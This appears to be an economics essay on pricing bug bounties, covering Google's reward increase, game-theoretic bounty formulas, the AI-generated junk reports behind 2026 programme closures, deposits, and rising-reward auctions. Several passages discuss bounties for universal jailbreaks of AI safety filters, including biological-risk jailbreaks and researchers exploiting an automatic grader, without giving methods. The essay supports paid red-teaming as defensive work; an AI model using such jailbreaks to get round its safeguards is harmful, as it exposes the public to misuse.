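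This is more than twice the average payment because about $52,000 of the additional spending went to higher payments for the 9.88 bugs a month that Google was already getting. By the same calculation, each extra high-merit report cost about $16,800.

These figures assume that the reward increase caused the whole rise. If half of the extra severe bugs would have been reported anyway, each of the others cost about $31,900. A further increase would probably also cost more per extra bug. If each 1% increase in pay kept raising the number of reports by the same average percentage as it did here, the next extra severe bug would cost about $28,000.

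A developer deciding whether to raise its bounty should compare these marginal costs with the value of a report. A report of a severe flaw could easily be worth $28,000 to Google. A developer can limit the increase to the tiers where it gets too few reports, which wastes less money on reports it would have received anyway.

### A formula based on a race with attackers

A developer might also set the bounty according to how much attackers would gain from finding the flaw first. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model a company whose product may contain a severe flaw. There are *n* ethical researchers and *m* attackers, who each decide how hard to search, and only the first to find the flaw gains anything. The company's best bounty is

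*p* = ½[*L* + (*a*/*b*)*W* − *r*] − (*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1)*a*/(2*mK*).

Here *L* is the company's loss if an attacker finds the flaw first, *W* is what the attacker would make, and *r* is the value of the recognition a researcher would receive. *K* is the chance that the flaw exists at release. The costs of searching harder are *a* for researchers and *b* for attackers.

The bounty rises with the company's loss and the attacker's gain, and it falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of recognition. Anthropic forbids participants in its bounty program from publishing their jailbreaks without permission, even after it has fixed them. By this formula, Anthropic should raise its bounty by half the value of the recognition they lose.

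Suppose there is one researcher and one attacker, each with a search cost of $50,000, and a 50% chance that the flaw exists. An attack would lose the company $250,000 and gain the attacker $50,000, and the recognition is worth $10,000 to the researcher. The first part of the formula comes to $145,000 and the second to $100,000, so the best bounty is the difference, $45,000. If the flaw exists, that bounty raises the researcher's chance of finding it first from 40% to about 51%.

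This lowers the company's expected cost, including the bounty, only from $75,000 to about $72,500. Gal-Or and colleagues prove that a bounty increases profit whenever their conditions hold, but their main model leaves out the fixed cost of running the programme. They acknowledge that this cost could make the programme not worth starting, and the $2,500 saved here would not pay for much staff time.

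If a second ethical researcher joins and everything else stays the same, the formula gives a negative number, so the company should offer no bounty. The basic model assumes that the number of researchers is fixed and that each searcher has an equal chance of finding the flaw even if nobody makes an effort. The two researchers would therefore beat the attacker about 62% of the time without any payment.

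This poorly describes someone who has to spend $10,000 worth of time before she can find anything. In an extension to the model, higher bounties attract more skilled researchers, which fits Google's experience better. The basic model also assumes that somebody will always find the flaw if it exists, so a bounty in that model can change who finds it first but can't uncover a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

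Two other assumptions matter for jailbreaks. Gal-Or and colleagues argue that one attacker's use of a flaw usually alerts the company and shuts out the others. But several people could use the same jailbreak without alerting the company. The formula also counts only the company's loss. If a jailbreak helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer that ignored that harm would set the bounty too low from the public's point of view.

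For less serious flaws, the simpler rule is to pay half the loss expected if no researcher reports the flaw first. This assumes that doubling the bounty doubles the number of reports. Google's average payment nearly tripled while its total reports rose by only 37%, so half is probably too much for flaws that researchers already report in large numbers. I would use the formula to check whether a bounty should go up or down, but I wouldn't rely on the dollar figure it gives.

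### What AI developers offer

OpenAI's maximum security bounty was $20,000 in 2023 and later rose to $100,000 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). OpenAI raised its reward ranges again in November 2026. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and the limit for exceptional cases remains $100,000.

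The $172,000 figure comes from applying bonuses to that limit. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The total of $171,925 implies another multiplier of 1.15 for a researcher at the top of the loyalty scheme. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that this is an example and that OpenAI has not paid anyone that amount.

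OpenAI's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic reports that the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure is the $30,000 base multiplied by the same three bonuses, so a newcomer without the loyalty bonus would receive less. The loyalty bonus may keep good researchers, but it does least for productive newcomers like those Google's increase attracted.

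OpenAI is also applying the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and topping up awards from the previous 30 days. If researchers expect similar treatment next time, they have less reason to hold back a finding until rates rise.

Rewards for safety flaws are lower. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays at most $7,500, according to the journalist Quinn, and covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak in its private biological-risk programme to $50,000.

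Anthropic's maximum bounty for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and is now $35,000. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives this history and also describes Google's AI bounty, which pays up to $20,000 depending on the importance of the product and the type of flaw. Google prioritizes AI systems that take harmful actions or leak sensitive data.

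| Programme | Main subject | Posted maximum | Reported payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google security, after July 2024 | Software flaws | $101,010 | $4,175 average |
| OpenAI security | Software flaws | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | $5,000 for one flaw, before the latest rise |
| OpenAI safety | Agents and misuse | $7,500 | $250 average over three months |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | – |
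| Google AI | Harmful actions and data leaks | $20,000 | – |

### Maximum rewards and actual payments

Google's average payment after the 2024 increase was about 4% of its posted maximum. This isn't dishonest, since most bugs are not the most severe kind. But a researcher deciding whether to start a search needs to know what a typical finding earns, and she can learn little about that from the maximum.

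The payment can also depend on how the company classifies a flaw. Punto Informatico reports that OpenAI paid the security firm Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. The same article gives access to users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw worth up to $100,000. An outsider can't tell whether the two flaws differed enough to justify the gap in price.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticised OpenAI's safety bounty in June 2026. It found that the programme had paid for only six vulnerabilities and the average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI did not announce it publicly until March 2026, so it is unclear how long the programme took to pay for six vulnerabilities.

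The post's preferred explanation for the small number of reports is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust. It also suggests that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. These explanations are hard to tell apart because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects. Low pay might also be a cause. At $100 an hour, $250 covers two and a half hours of work, including the write-up.

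OpenAI says its programme exists to reward bug fixes and can't pay for requests for general product improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. A report must therefore describe a problem that OpenAI can fix through clear steps. Engineers also need to reproduce a failure reliably to check that their repair has worked.

The 50% reproducibility threshold for hijacked agents may be less strict than it looks. The post notes that the programme's rules allow partial or probabilistic attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. The programme could therefore accept the rare but dangerous failures that worry the critics, though researchers can't know in advance how much proof OpenAI will want. These rules are a reasonable way to limit weak reports, but they don't justify paying little for valid ones.

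A programme with six paid reports can't estimate an elasticity. Even with hundreds of bugs, Google's interval for the top tier ran from about 2 to 32. A smaller developer can learn more from how many people apply, how many begin testing, and how many hours they spend. It can raise the price for one type of flaw and leave another unchanged for comparison. It should avoid redefining the tiers at the same time, and it can ask reviewers to grade old and new reports together without seeing the dates. If a higher price brings more hours of testing but no more valid reports, the remaining flaws may be hard to find. If the hours don't increase either, the price may still be too low, or the right people may not have heard about it.

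## Keeping invalid reports affordable

A developer that posts a bounty pays only for valid reports, but it has to read the invalid ones too. That was manageable when a convincing report took hours to write. Someone who has found no vulnerability can now use an AI model to write such a report in about a minute.

If a developer pays $5,000 for a valid report, a guess with a 0.1% chance of being right earns $5 on average. If the guess takes three hours to write, at $100 an hour, the sender loses $295 on average. If an AI model writes it for $1, the sender gains $4 on average and can repeat this a thousand times.

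Triage costs haven't fallen to match. If an engineer paid $100 an hour needs an hour to check each report, the developer spends $100,000 checking a thousand of these guesses and gets one valid report. Turso, a database company, closed its bounty in May 2026 for this reason. The company said a bad report took perhaps a minute to generate and hours to deal with, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*

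If a valid report is worth *v*, the bounty is *p* and triage costs *t*, the developer loses money on average by reading a report unless its chance of being valid is at least *t*/(*v* − *p*). For a report worth $10,000, that threshold is 2%, while the sender breaks even at 0.02%. Senders can therefore profit from submitting reports that the developer loses money by reading.

In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, suggests paying less. A bounty below $1,000 would make the guess with a 0.1% chance of success unprofitable, but it would also put off researchers who do real work. In the same article, Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's bounties, says any payment can be enough of an incentive when AI labour is so cheap.

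### Closures and pauses in 2026

The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty on 31 January. They had confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% from 2025 on. The number of reports also doubled in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, told Computer Weekly that each report took longer to check because the bad ones had become long, detailed and plausible. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the maintainers said bounties gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

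After a month of taking reports elsewhere, curl (2026) returned to the bounty platform HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them, according to The Hacker News (2026). At those rates, curl was confirming more than six times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025, but it was also receiving over three-quarters more reports that were not vulnerabilities.

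Ending the bounty did not shrink the queue. It may have driven away people who submitted guesses, but AI tools were also improving over the same months. Stenberg thought nearly every report in April was AI-assisted and most were good. The figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

On 27 March, HackerOne stopped taking submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which pools donations to reward people who find flaws in open-source software. HackerOne (2026) says it did so because AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could repair them, although IT Brew lists the programme among those that closed because of junk reports. The programme paid only after a project had fixed a flaw and published an advisory, so the projects had already dealt with most of the false reports. One of them, Node.js, then had to pause its own bounty because the money came from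 HackerOne's programme (*Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

Google's open-source bounty, one of the two comparison programmes in the study of Google's rewards, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October. Google attributed the pause to automated submissions and said the "vast majority" were invalid, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). The bounty still accepts reports about the software supply chain. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, but has not promised to reopen the bounty to product vulnerabilities.

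Intel also appears to have suspended its bounty, which paid up to $100,000 per flaw. It gave no reason (Downing, 2026, *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*), so the suspension should not be counted as another closure caused by AI.

### Real findings have increased too

A full queue may contain many valid reports. An engineer at GitHub, the code-hosting site, said it has received more legitimate reports as well as more that lack proof or real impact, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026). Google has cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their old level, yet SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Google expects its total payments to rise in 2026. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March update and 966 in September's, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026),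 although the company's own AI tools account for some of the increase.

Some reports are accurate but not useful. In March, Google complained about reports with invented explanations, but also about reports of real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that people using the same tools were sending the Linux security list the same findings.

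Invalid reports and an excess of valid ones need different solutions. A developer can discourage invalid reports by making them harder or more expensive to send. If it can't keep up with valid reports, it needs to add engineers to fix the flaws or pay less for those that AI tools now find easily. A deposit won't help with valid reports, because the people who send them get their money back.

### Proof, reputation and limits

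Many programmes now require a reproducer, a working demonstration that the buyer can run. GitHub began requiring one in May, and Google told researchers reporting Android and Chrome flaws to send little else. Daniel Andrew of the security firm Intruder told IT Brew that junk reports can't contain a good reproducer. He accepts that the rule will exclude some real flaws, but expects those to be less important.

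This is probably the best first step, because reviewers can reject a failed demonstration much faster than a long argument. It may not be enough, though. Google demanded stronger proof for some reports to its open-source programme in March and still had to pause the programme in October. Researchers also sometimes can't provide proof legally. The security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and received no bounty, because the reviewers wanted a demonstration that would have amounted to an attack.

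A developer can check a reported jailbreak by automatically rerunning the researcher's input, which should remove many false claims. But a biologist may still have to check whether the answers would help somebody work with a pathogen. Researchers can also exploit an automatic grader, as they did in Anthropic's earlier bounty.

A program with a reputation threshold decides whether to read a researcher's report based on her past reports. Node.js first required a HackerOne "Signal" score of at least 1.0, then on 19 February stopped newcomers without a score from submitting through the platform. They can still contact the security team on Slack, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A threshold saves time immediately, but beginners can't build a record with a program that won't read their reports.

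Submission limits can hurt productive researchers most because they treat everyone alike. In June Apple capped the number of reports each researcher can have open at once. Bynario, a seven-person firm in Milan, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks, and it reached the cap before it could report a serious one. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, says Apple later contacted the firm and investigated, and Apple's security advisory credits Bynario's founder. Apple lets capped researchers request room for urgent findings, but reviewing those requests also takes time.

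### GitHub's redesign

GitHub combined several of these measures on 27 July. It replaced its payment ranges with fixed amounts, lowered payments to the public, and set up a permanent tier for invited researchers. The old ranges below come from The Hacker News, and the new rates from GitHub (2026).

| Severity | Old payout | New public payout | New invited payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
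| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000+ | $10,000 | $30,000+ |

The public rates are half the bottom of the old ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, and less than half for low-severity ones. The invited rates all fall within the old ranges, some at the top. GitHub describes the invited tier as better paid, which is true relative to the new public rates, but a researcher whose reports already earned the old maximum gets no clear raise.

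To qualify for the invited tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Two high findings earn $10,000 at the public rate and would have earned $40,000 at the invited rate, so she gives up $30,000 if she qualifies that way. With seven low findings she gives up only $5,250. This gives a newcomer a reason to collect small flaws first and hold back a serious one until she has been invited, although GitHub says it wants better reports rather than more of them. While she waits, somebody else may report the serious flaw, and GitHub's users remain at risk.

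GitHub also has a Signal requirement, and newcomers below the threshold can make up to four initial submissions. The Hacker News points out that this leaves little room for someone who is still learning how GitHub works, or whose valid finding gets a low score at first.

The limit probably does more than the pay cut to stop guessing. A 0.1% chance of a $250 payment is worth 25 cents, so nobody should spend $1 on it. But the same chance of a $10,000 payment for a critical vulnerability is still worth $10. A guesser who can send only four reports has little to gain from either, unless he can easily open new accounts.

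### Asking for a deposit

With a refundable deposit, the sender puts down money with each report and loses it if the developer rejects the report. A guess that costs $1 to make and has a 0.1% chance of earning $5,000 gains the sender $4 on average without a deposit, but a $20 deposit turns that gain into an average loss of about $16.

A researcher whose reports are valid 60% of the time loses an average of $8 in deposits per report but earns an average of $3,000, so the deposit should hardly affect her decision to submit.

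The $20 deposit, however, stops only the worst guesses. Reports become worth sending again once their chance of success passes about 0.42%, or one in 239. At that rate the developer spends $23,900 on triage for each valid report and recovers less than $5,000 from deposits. A $100 deposit would cover the whole cost of checking a failed report and raise the sender's break-even chance to about 2%. The good researcher would then lose $40 per report on average. But $100 is too much for a $250 bounty, because a beginner who is right a quarter of the time would lose $12.50 per report before counting her work.

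Deposits exclude people who can't easily send money as well as people who don't have it. A student without an international bank card may be unable to pay $20, and a firm like Bynario would have $5,000 tied up if it sent 50 reports with $100 deposits. Somebody who finds a flaw by chance may decide that reporting it isn't worth the trouble. Cantina, a bounty platform, reduces the risk to honest researchers by returning deposits on rejected reports made in good faith and keeping them only for spam and low-effort AI reports. Somebody then has to judge which rejected reports were made in good faith.

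A buyer could also abuse the system. Any bounty gives it a reason to reject valid reports, since each rejection saves $5,000, and the extra $20 adds little to that. But the $20 also lets a buyer make money from reports it never reads. Rejecting 1,000 of them would bring in $20,000, and the buyer could attract them by advertising a large maximum payment and keeping the definition of a valid report vague.

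That definition matters especially for jailbreaks, where developers often reserve the final decision. To earn researchers' trust in a deposit, a developer should give forfeited money to someone else, such as a charity, and let an outsider hear appeals. It should also return the deposit and pay the bounty if it later fixes a flaw it had called invalid.

### What the restrictions cost

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, try to work out when such rules leave a company worse off. They extend the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, in which researchers race attackers to find a flaw. In the extended model, researchers also bear a cost of taking part, which can represent a deposit or the time needed to build a reproducer, and they join only if their expected profit covers it. Attackers don't bear this cost because they don't submit reports.

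The company's expected cost, leaving out minor flaws, is

*K*(*BL* + *Gp*) + *βE*.

*K* is again the chance that the flaw exists, *L* the loss from an attack and *p* the bounty. *B* and *G* are the chances that an attacker or a researcher, respectively, finds the flaw first. *E* is the researchers' total effort, and *β* is the triage work that each unit of effort creates. Stricter rules reduce *E*, which reduces triage work but makes attackers more likely to find the flaw first.

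In the main example, stricter rules cut the number of researchers from about 26 to 9. If triage is free (*β* = 0), the company's cost rises from 13.10 to 14.28 in the model's units. If *β* is 0.4, the cost falls from 16.80 to 15.75. The rules lower the company's cost once *β* exceeds about 0.21, and that threshold rises with the damage an attack would do. The threshold was above zero in all fourteen sets of assumptions that Oyama and colleagues tried.

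These results assume that the company keeps its bounty the same when the rules change. If it sets a new bounty each time, the stricter rules never help it in the main example, because it could have reduced the number of researchers by paying less.

The harm can be hard to see. The researchers who remain have fewer rivals and each search harder, so each one's chance of finding the flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. A platform that tracked only its active researchers' success would conclude that the rules were working, even as attackers found more of the flaws.

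The model's largest omission is spam. It assumes that every report results from an expert's real search and costs the same to process. Platforms introduced the rules to keep out people who haven't searched at all, so the model leaves out the rules' intended benefit. It is useful for estimating what a company loses by discouraging good researchers, but a poor guide to whether a $20 deposit is worthwhile overall.

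The numbers are also illustrative. *β* isn't a dollar cost per report, and attackers win most races in the main example. If they win a smaller, more plausible share, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, so rules that hurt the company in the main example might help it.

A developer can still use one test from the paper. The rules have helped if they save more on triage and bounties than the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the cost of an attack. If an attack would cost $250,000 and the rules save $300,000 a year, losing one such report a year is acceptable. If the developer loses two, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found those flaws.

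### Whether another format would help

A procurement auction could make the problem of invalid reports worse. Genuine researchers won't sell for less than another buyer would pay or less than the write-up costs them, but someone with a fabricated report will accept almost any price. The lowest-priced reports are therefore the most likely to be false. If 100 people submit fabricated reports at $50 each, the developer may have to check all of them before it reaches the first real finding. It could check every report before the bidding starts, but that would take as much triage as a bounty.

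A rising-reward auction attracts more guesses the longer it goes without a valid report. When the reward is $5,000, a $20 deposit discourages someone whose report has a 0.1% chance of being valid. At $50,000, the same guess earns about $29 on average even with the deposit. The deposit would have to rise to about $49 to discourage it.

In a prize contest, the developer has to check and compare a large batch of entries at the deadline. It can lower the cost of checking them by inviting a limited number of people and having them attack a test system that records successes automatically.

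A tender comes closest to avoiding the problem of invalid reports. The developer reads a few proposals and then one firm's findings, and the firm gets nothing extra for adding false ones. But the developer has to judge beforehand whether the firm is competent and afterwards whether it did the work. AI can also write a convincing proposal, so the developer should check a bidder's past work or pay for a short trial before signing a contract.

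Developers can also keep a bounty and pay someone else to triage the reports. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that most of its customers do this, and that curl suffered more because open-source projects have small teams. HackerOne sells this service, but his point about small teams is fair. The customer still pays for triage through the platform's fees, and it has to let the platform's staff read the reports. That may be fine for a report about a faulty login page, but it is riskier for one containing a working jailbreak for biological weapons.

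## Running an auction with a rising reward

Setting a fixed bounty requires guessing what a flaw will cost to find. Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, proposed a rising-reward auction, in which competition between testers sets the price.

In Ozment's scheme, the developer gives testers access to the product and announces a starting reward, *R*₀, which grows by a fixed amount, *r*, each day. After *t* days without a claim, the reward is *R*₀ + *rt*. The first person to report a new flaw, with a working demonstration, gets all or part of this amount, depending on the flaw's severity. For example, a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control might earn the whole reward, one that gives an existing user extra privileges might earn four-fifths, and a defect in the user interface might earn a tenth. An independent intermediary checks the report, grades it and pays. The reward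 then drops back to *R*₀ and starts growing again, and anyone who later reports the same flaw gets nothing.

Every valid report resets the reward, however minor the flaw. If the reward has climbed from $5,000 to $40,000, someone who reports a minor flaw can collect $4,000, and the next person to report a serious one may get little more than $5,000.

The scheme saves money when a product has many easy flaws. Suppose testers report 20 in the first 20 days. A fixed bounty of $10,000 would cost $200,000. A reward that starts at $5,000, grows by $100 a day and resets after each report would cost at most $102,000, because 20 days of growth add only $2,000 in total. The reward can still reach $10,000 for a hard flaw if 50 days pass without a report.

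Ozment's budget formula follows from the same reasoning. If the auction lasts *T* days and testers report *v* serious flaws, the developer pays at most *rT* + *vR*₀, though *v* is hard to estimate. With $50,000, the developer could run the auction for 200 days and buy six flaws.

### What an unclaimed reward is supposed to measure

Schechter also wanted a number that customers could use to compare products. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in it. Suppose a developer pays $10,000 for every new flaw, repairs each one, and eventually stops receiving reports. Schechter argues that the cost to break the system must then be at least $10,000, since anyone who could find a flaw for less would have taken the money. With a rising reward, the developer can reach that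 point without paying $10,000 for each easy flaw.

Ozment illustrates this with an invented firm, SecureCompany. Before releasing its product, the firm sets a starting reward of $100 and offers a tenth of the reward for defects that don't affect security. A tester called Alice finds one after ten hours, when the reward is $110, and earns $11. Two months later, after 14 days without any reports, the reward has reached $436 and SecureCompany releases the product.

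The example's text gives the growth rate as $1 a day, but its calculations use $1 an hour. At $1 a day the reward would have reached only $114. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, reprints the example with the hourly rate and renames the firm DiligentCompany.

After the release, SecureCompany starts again at $250, but only for security flaws. Testers report four flaws and then nothing for 32 days, so the firm advertises its unclaimed reward of $1,018. (If the reward grew by $1 a day, it would be $282.) A rival, BigCompetitor, points to the four flaws and boasts that nobody has found any in its own product. SecureCompany responds by paying $100, through an intermediary, for a flaw in BigCompetitor's product. SecureCompany now claims that its product costs at least $250 to break and BigCompetitor's costs at most $100.

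The $100 price is weak evidence of what the search cost, since the finder has already spent that money by the time of the sale. Schechter argues that a criminal could have bought the flaw for the same price. That is true of this flaw, but the next one may cost far more.

### Why silence can mislead

The claim about SecureCompany's own product has the same weakness as any bounty that brings in no reports, because hardly anyone may have looked. Suppose a filter has one flaw left, and each person searching has a 2% chance of finding it in any week. If one person searches for ten weeks, there is an 82% chance that she finds nothing. If 20 people search for ten weeks, the chance that they all find nothing is about 2%. A developer that initially put the chance of a flaw at 50% should still put it at 45% after one person's search, but below 2% after twenty people's, even though the unclaimed reward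 would be the same size in both cases.

In his 2007 dissertation, Ozment argues that a rising reward corrects for a shortage of searchers, because it keeps growing until more people join. This is an advantage over counting reported flaws, but it works only if capable people hear about the reward and can take part. An invitation-only bounty for a biological-weapons filter can't attract anyone the developer hasn't invited, however high the reward goes. And a freelancer who can't afford to search for ten weeks without finding anything may stay away even when the reward is larger than the average cost of finding a flaw.

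Somebody may also have found a flaw and be waiting for the reward to rise. Schechter expected competition to limit this. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait until the reward exceeds the next tester's cost, because the next tester would then find it and claim the reward. But if only one person can find the flaw, she can wait without risking losing the reward to another tester.

Even an accurate cost to break measures only part of the danger. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, distinguish the strength of software from the risk it faces, which also depends on the number of adversaries and their incentives. Ozment reasons that a criminal who wants money would rather claim a reward than commit a crime that earned no more. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.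 Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break may be strong enough to protect $100, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak doesn't meet this condition, because its finder can use it repeatedly and share it.

### Getting people to start searching

Auction theorists would call Schechter's scheme a reverse Dutch auction, because the buyer raises the price until a seller accepts, whereas in a Dutch auction the seller lowers it until a buyer accepts. Ozment preferred a standing offer to sealed or open bidding, partly for its speed. He also thought that if a developer accepted sealed bids at any time, instead of on set dates, bidders would assume they had few rivals and ask for more. A standing offer also makes collusion harder, because it doesn't show testers how many others are taking part.

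The argument about speed is strongest when a flaw is already for sale on the black market. Anyone who buys it can report it to the developer for the reward, so the people who know about it have reason to report it quickly. But a lone finder can delay under a rising reward, just as she can before a sealed auction closes.

Ozment classifies the scheme as a sequential auction with high entry costs. It is sequential because the developer buys one flaw after another. Part of a tester's entry cost is the time she spends learning the product, which she can spread over several flaws. If she needs 40 hours to learn a filter and another 60 to find each flaw, at $100 an hour her first flaw costs her $10,000, but four flaws cost her an average of $7,000 each.

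A researcher is more willing to start if she expects several chances to be paid. Ozment suggests a high starting reward for the first flaw or first few flaws, then a reasonably high minimum afterwards. Making the reward grow faster or jump suddenly could have the same effect. The developer spends more at the beginning, but it gets a group of testers who already know the product and will compete to find later flaws. But the developer may pay its highest reward for the flaw that is easiest to find.

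He also wants the developer to commit to running the auction until it has paid out a stated amount or a stated period has passed, whichever comes first. The intermediary should hold the promised money in escrow and return whatever is left at the end. These seem to be his most useful changes for AI testing, where a researcher may need weeks to learn how a safeguard behaves. They would also help with a fixed bounty.

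### How a developer could cheat

A rising reward gives a developer ways to cheat that a fixed bounty doesn't. Once the reward has grown large, the developer can have an accomplice claim it with a planted bug, which resets the reward to its starting level. The developer can also advertise a high opening reward to attract testers, then have the accomplice claim it. Or the accomplice can report bugs the developer already knows about until the promised budget runs out, ending the auction early.

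Ozment lists two other ways the developer can avoid paying the full reward. It can refuse to pay for a valid report by falsely calling it a duplicate. And if the rules reduce the reward when attackers use a flaw before the repair is ready, the developer can release an attack itself.

An intermediary that checks reports and makes the payments should prevent false claims of duplication. Ozment's defense against the other methods is mostly that they would harm the developer. Each planted bug makes the product look less secure, and resetting a large reward loses good publicity. The developer also has to explain in its accounts how the accomplice returned the money. Resetting the reward may not save much either, since a tester holding out for $10,000 can wait for it to reach that level again.

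These deterrents are probably weaker for AI developers. A developer doesn't need to plant a jailbreak if its staff already know of several it hasn't fixed. It also doesn't need to use a serious one, because any valid report resets the reward and a trivial one causes little embarrassment.

There are two fairly simple protections. Before the auction opens, the developer can give the intermediary a list of the flaws it already knows about, which then can't earn a reward. The rules can also tie the size of the reset to the severity of the flaw. A report that earns a tenth of the reward could remove a tenth of the growth, so a reward that had climbed from $5,000 to $40,000 would fall only to $36,500.

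### How long a finder should wait

Honest researchers can also delay repairs by waiting for the reward to grow. Let *h* be the rediscovery rate, the chance per day that someone else finds and reports the same flaw. If *h* is constant, the chance that nobody else has reported the flaw after *t* days is exp(−*ht*). A researcher who waits *t* days therefore receives, on average,

*V*(*t*) = (*R*₀ + *rt*) exp(−*ht*).

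The rate at which this changes is

*V*′(*t*) = [*r* − *h*(*R*₀ + *rt*)] exp(−*ht*).

The term in square brackets compares the gain from waiting another day, *r*, with the expected loss, which is *h* times the current reward. She should wait while the gain is larger and report when the two are equal, which happens when the reward reaches *r*/*h*. If the reward is already above that level, she should report immediately.

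If the reward grows by $100 a day and the rediscovery rate is 1% a day, a researcher maximizes her average payment by reporting when the reward reaches $10,000. If she finds the flaw when the reward is $5,000, she waits 50 days, with a 61% chance that nobody else reports it first. Her average payment is $6,065, compared with $5,000 for reporting at once.

| Rediscovery rate per day | Reward at which she reports | Planned wait from $5,000 | Chance that nobody reports first | Average payment |
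|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $40,000 | 350 days | 42% | $16,674 |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | 150 days | 47% | $9,447 |
| 1% | $10,000 | 50 days | 61% | $6,065 |
| 2% | $5,000 | None | 100% | $5,000 |

Under a fixed bounty (*r* = 0), the researcher's average payment falls from the first day, so she should report immediately unless she expects the developer to raise the bounty. A fixed bounty of $6,065 would be worth as much to her as the rising reward in the 1% example, and the developer would hear about the flaw 50 days sooner.

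To give researchers no reason to wait, the developer has to keep *r* at or below *hR*₀. The starting reward must take at least as long to double as another researcher would take, on average, to report the same flaw. With a starting reward of $5,000 and a rediscovery rate of 1% a day, the reward can grow by at most $50 a day.

Nobody knows *h* beforehand. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes the rising reward as compensation for each new bug being harder to find. It warns that the starting reward and growth rate are hard to set when the amount of work, the competition and the overlap between researchers' findings are all uncertain.

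### Evidence on rediscovery

Some evidence suggests that a rate of 1% a day is too high for ordinary software. For his 2007 dissertation, Ozment studied Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. He used finders' published reports and emails to check whether people credited with the same flaw had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited anyone, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders.

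Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a patch. If every flaw had stayed open for 90 days, these figures would imply a rediscovery rate of about 0.09% a day. The true rate may have been higher, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone who reported a flaw. The rate may also be higher in an auction, since these people weren't competing for a growing reward.

At 0.09% a day, if the reward grew by $100 a day, a researcher would wait for it to exceed $110,000, which would take nearly three years. The developer could prevent this by letting the reward grow by less than $4.50 a day, but then it would take about three years to double and would hardly differ from a fixed bounty.

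The rediscovery rate could be even lower if a product contains very many flaws and people find them roughly at random. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. Ozment accepts that if people don't tend to find the easy flaws first, testers have little reason to fear rediscovery, and a rising reward may not be useful.

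Rediscovery is probably faster now for flaws that AI tools can find, as Torvalds's complaint about repeated reports suggests, so a developer could reasonably expect people who find such flaws to report them quickly. The developer would wait longest for unusual flaws that take a rare skill to find, which its own staff are also most likely to miss.

### Resets, rivals and other complications

The simple formula assumes that the reward has no ceiling and that the researcher has no other buyer, cares only about her average payment, and doesn't mind when she gets it. A researcher who needs the money or dislikes risk will report earlier. Severity by itself doesn't change when she reports, because someone who will receive a tenth of the reward gains a tenth as much from waiting and risks a tenth as much.

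Other finders may also wait, so the rediscovery rate may not be constant. It may be close to zero for the first few weeks and rise sharply once the reward is high enough to tempt them. If finders know this, they have less reason to fear a short delay.

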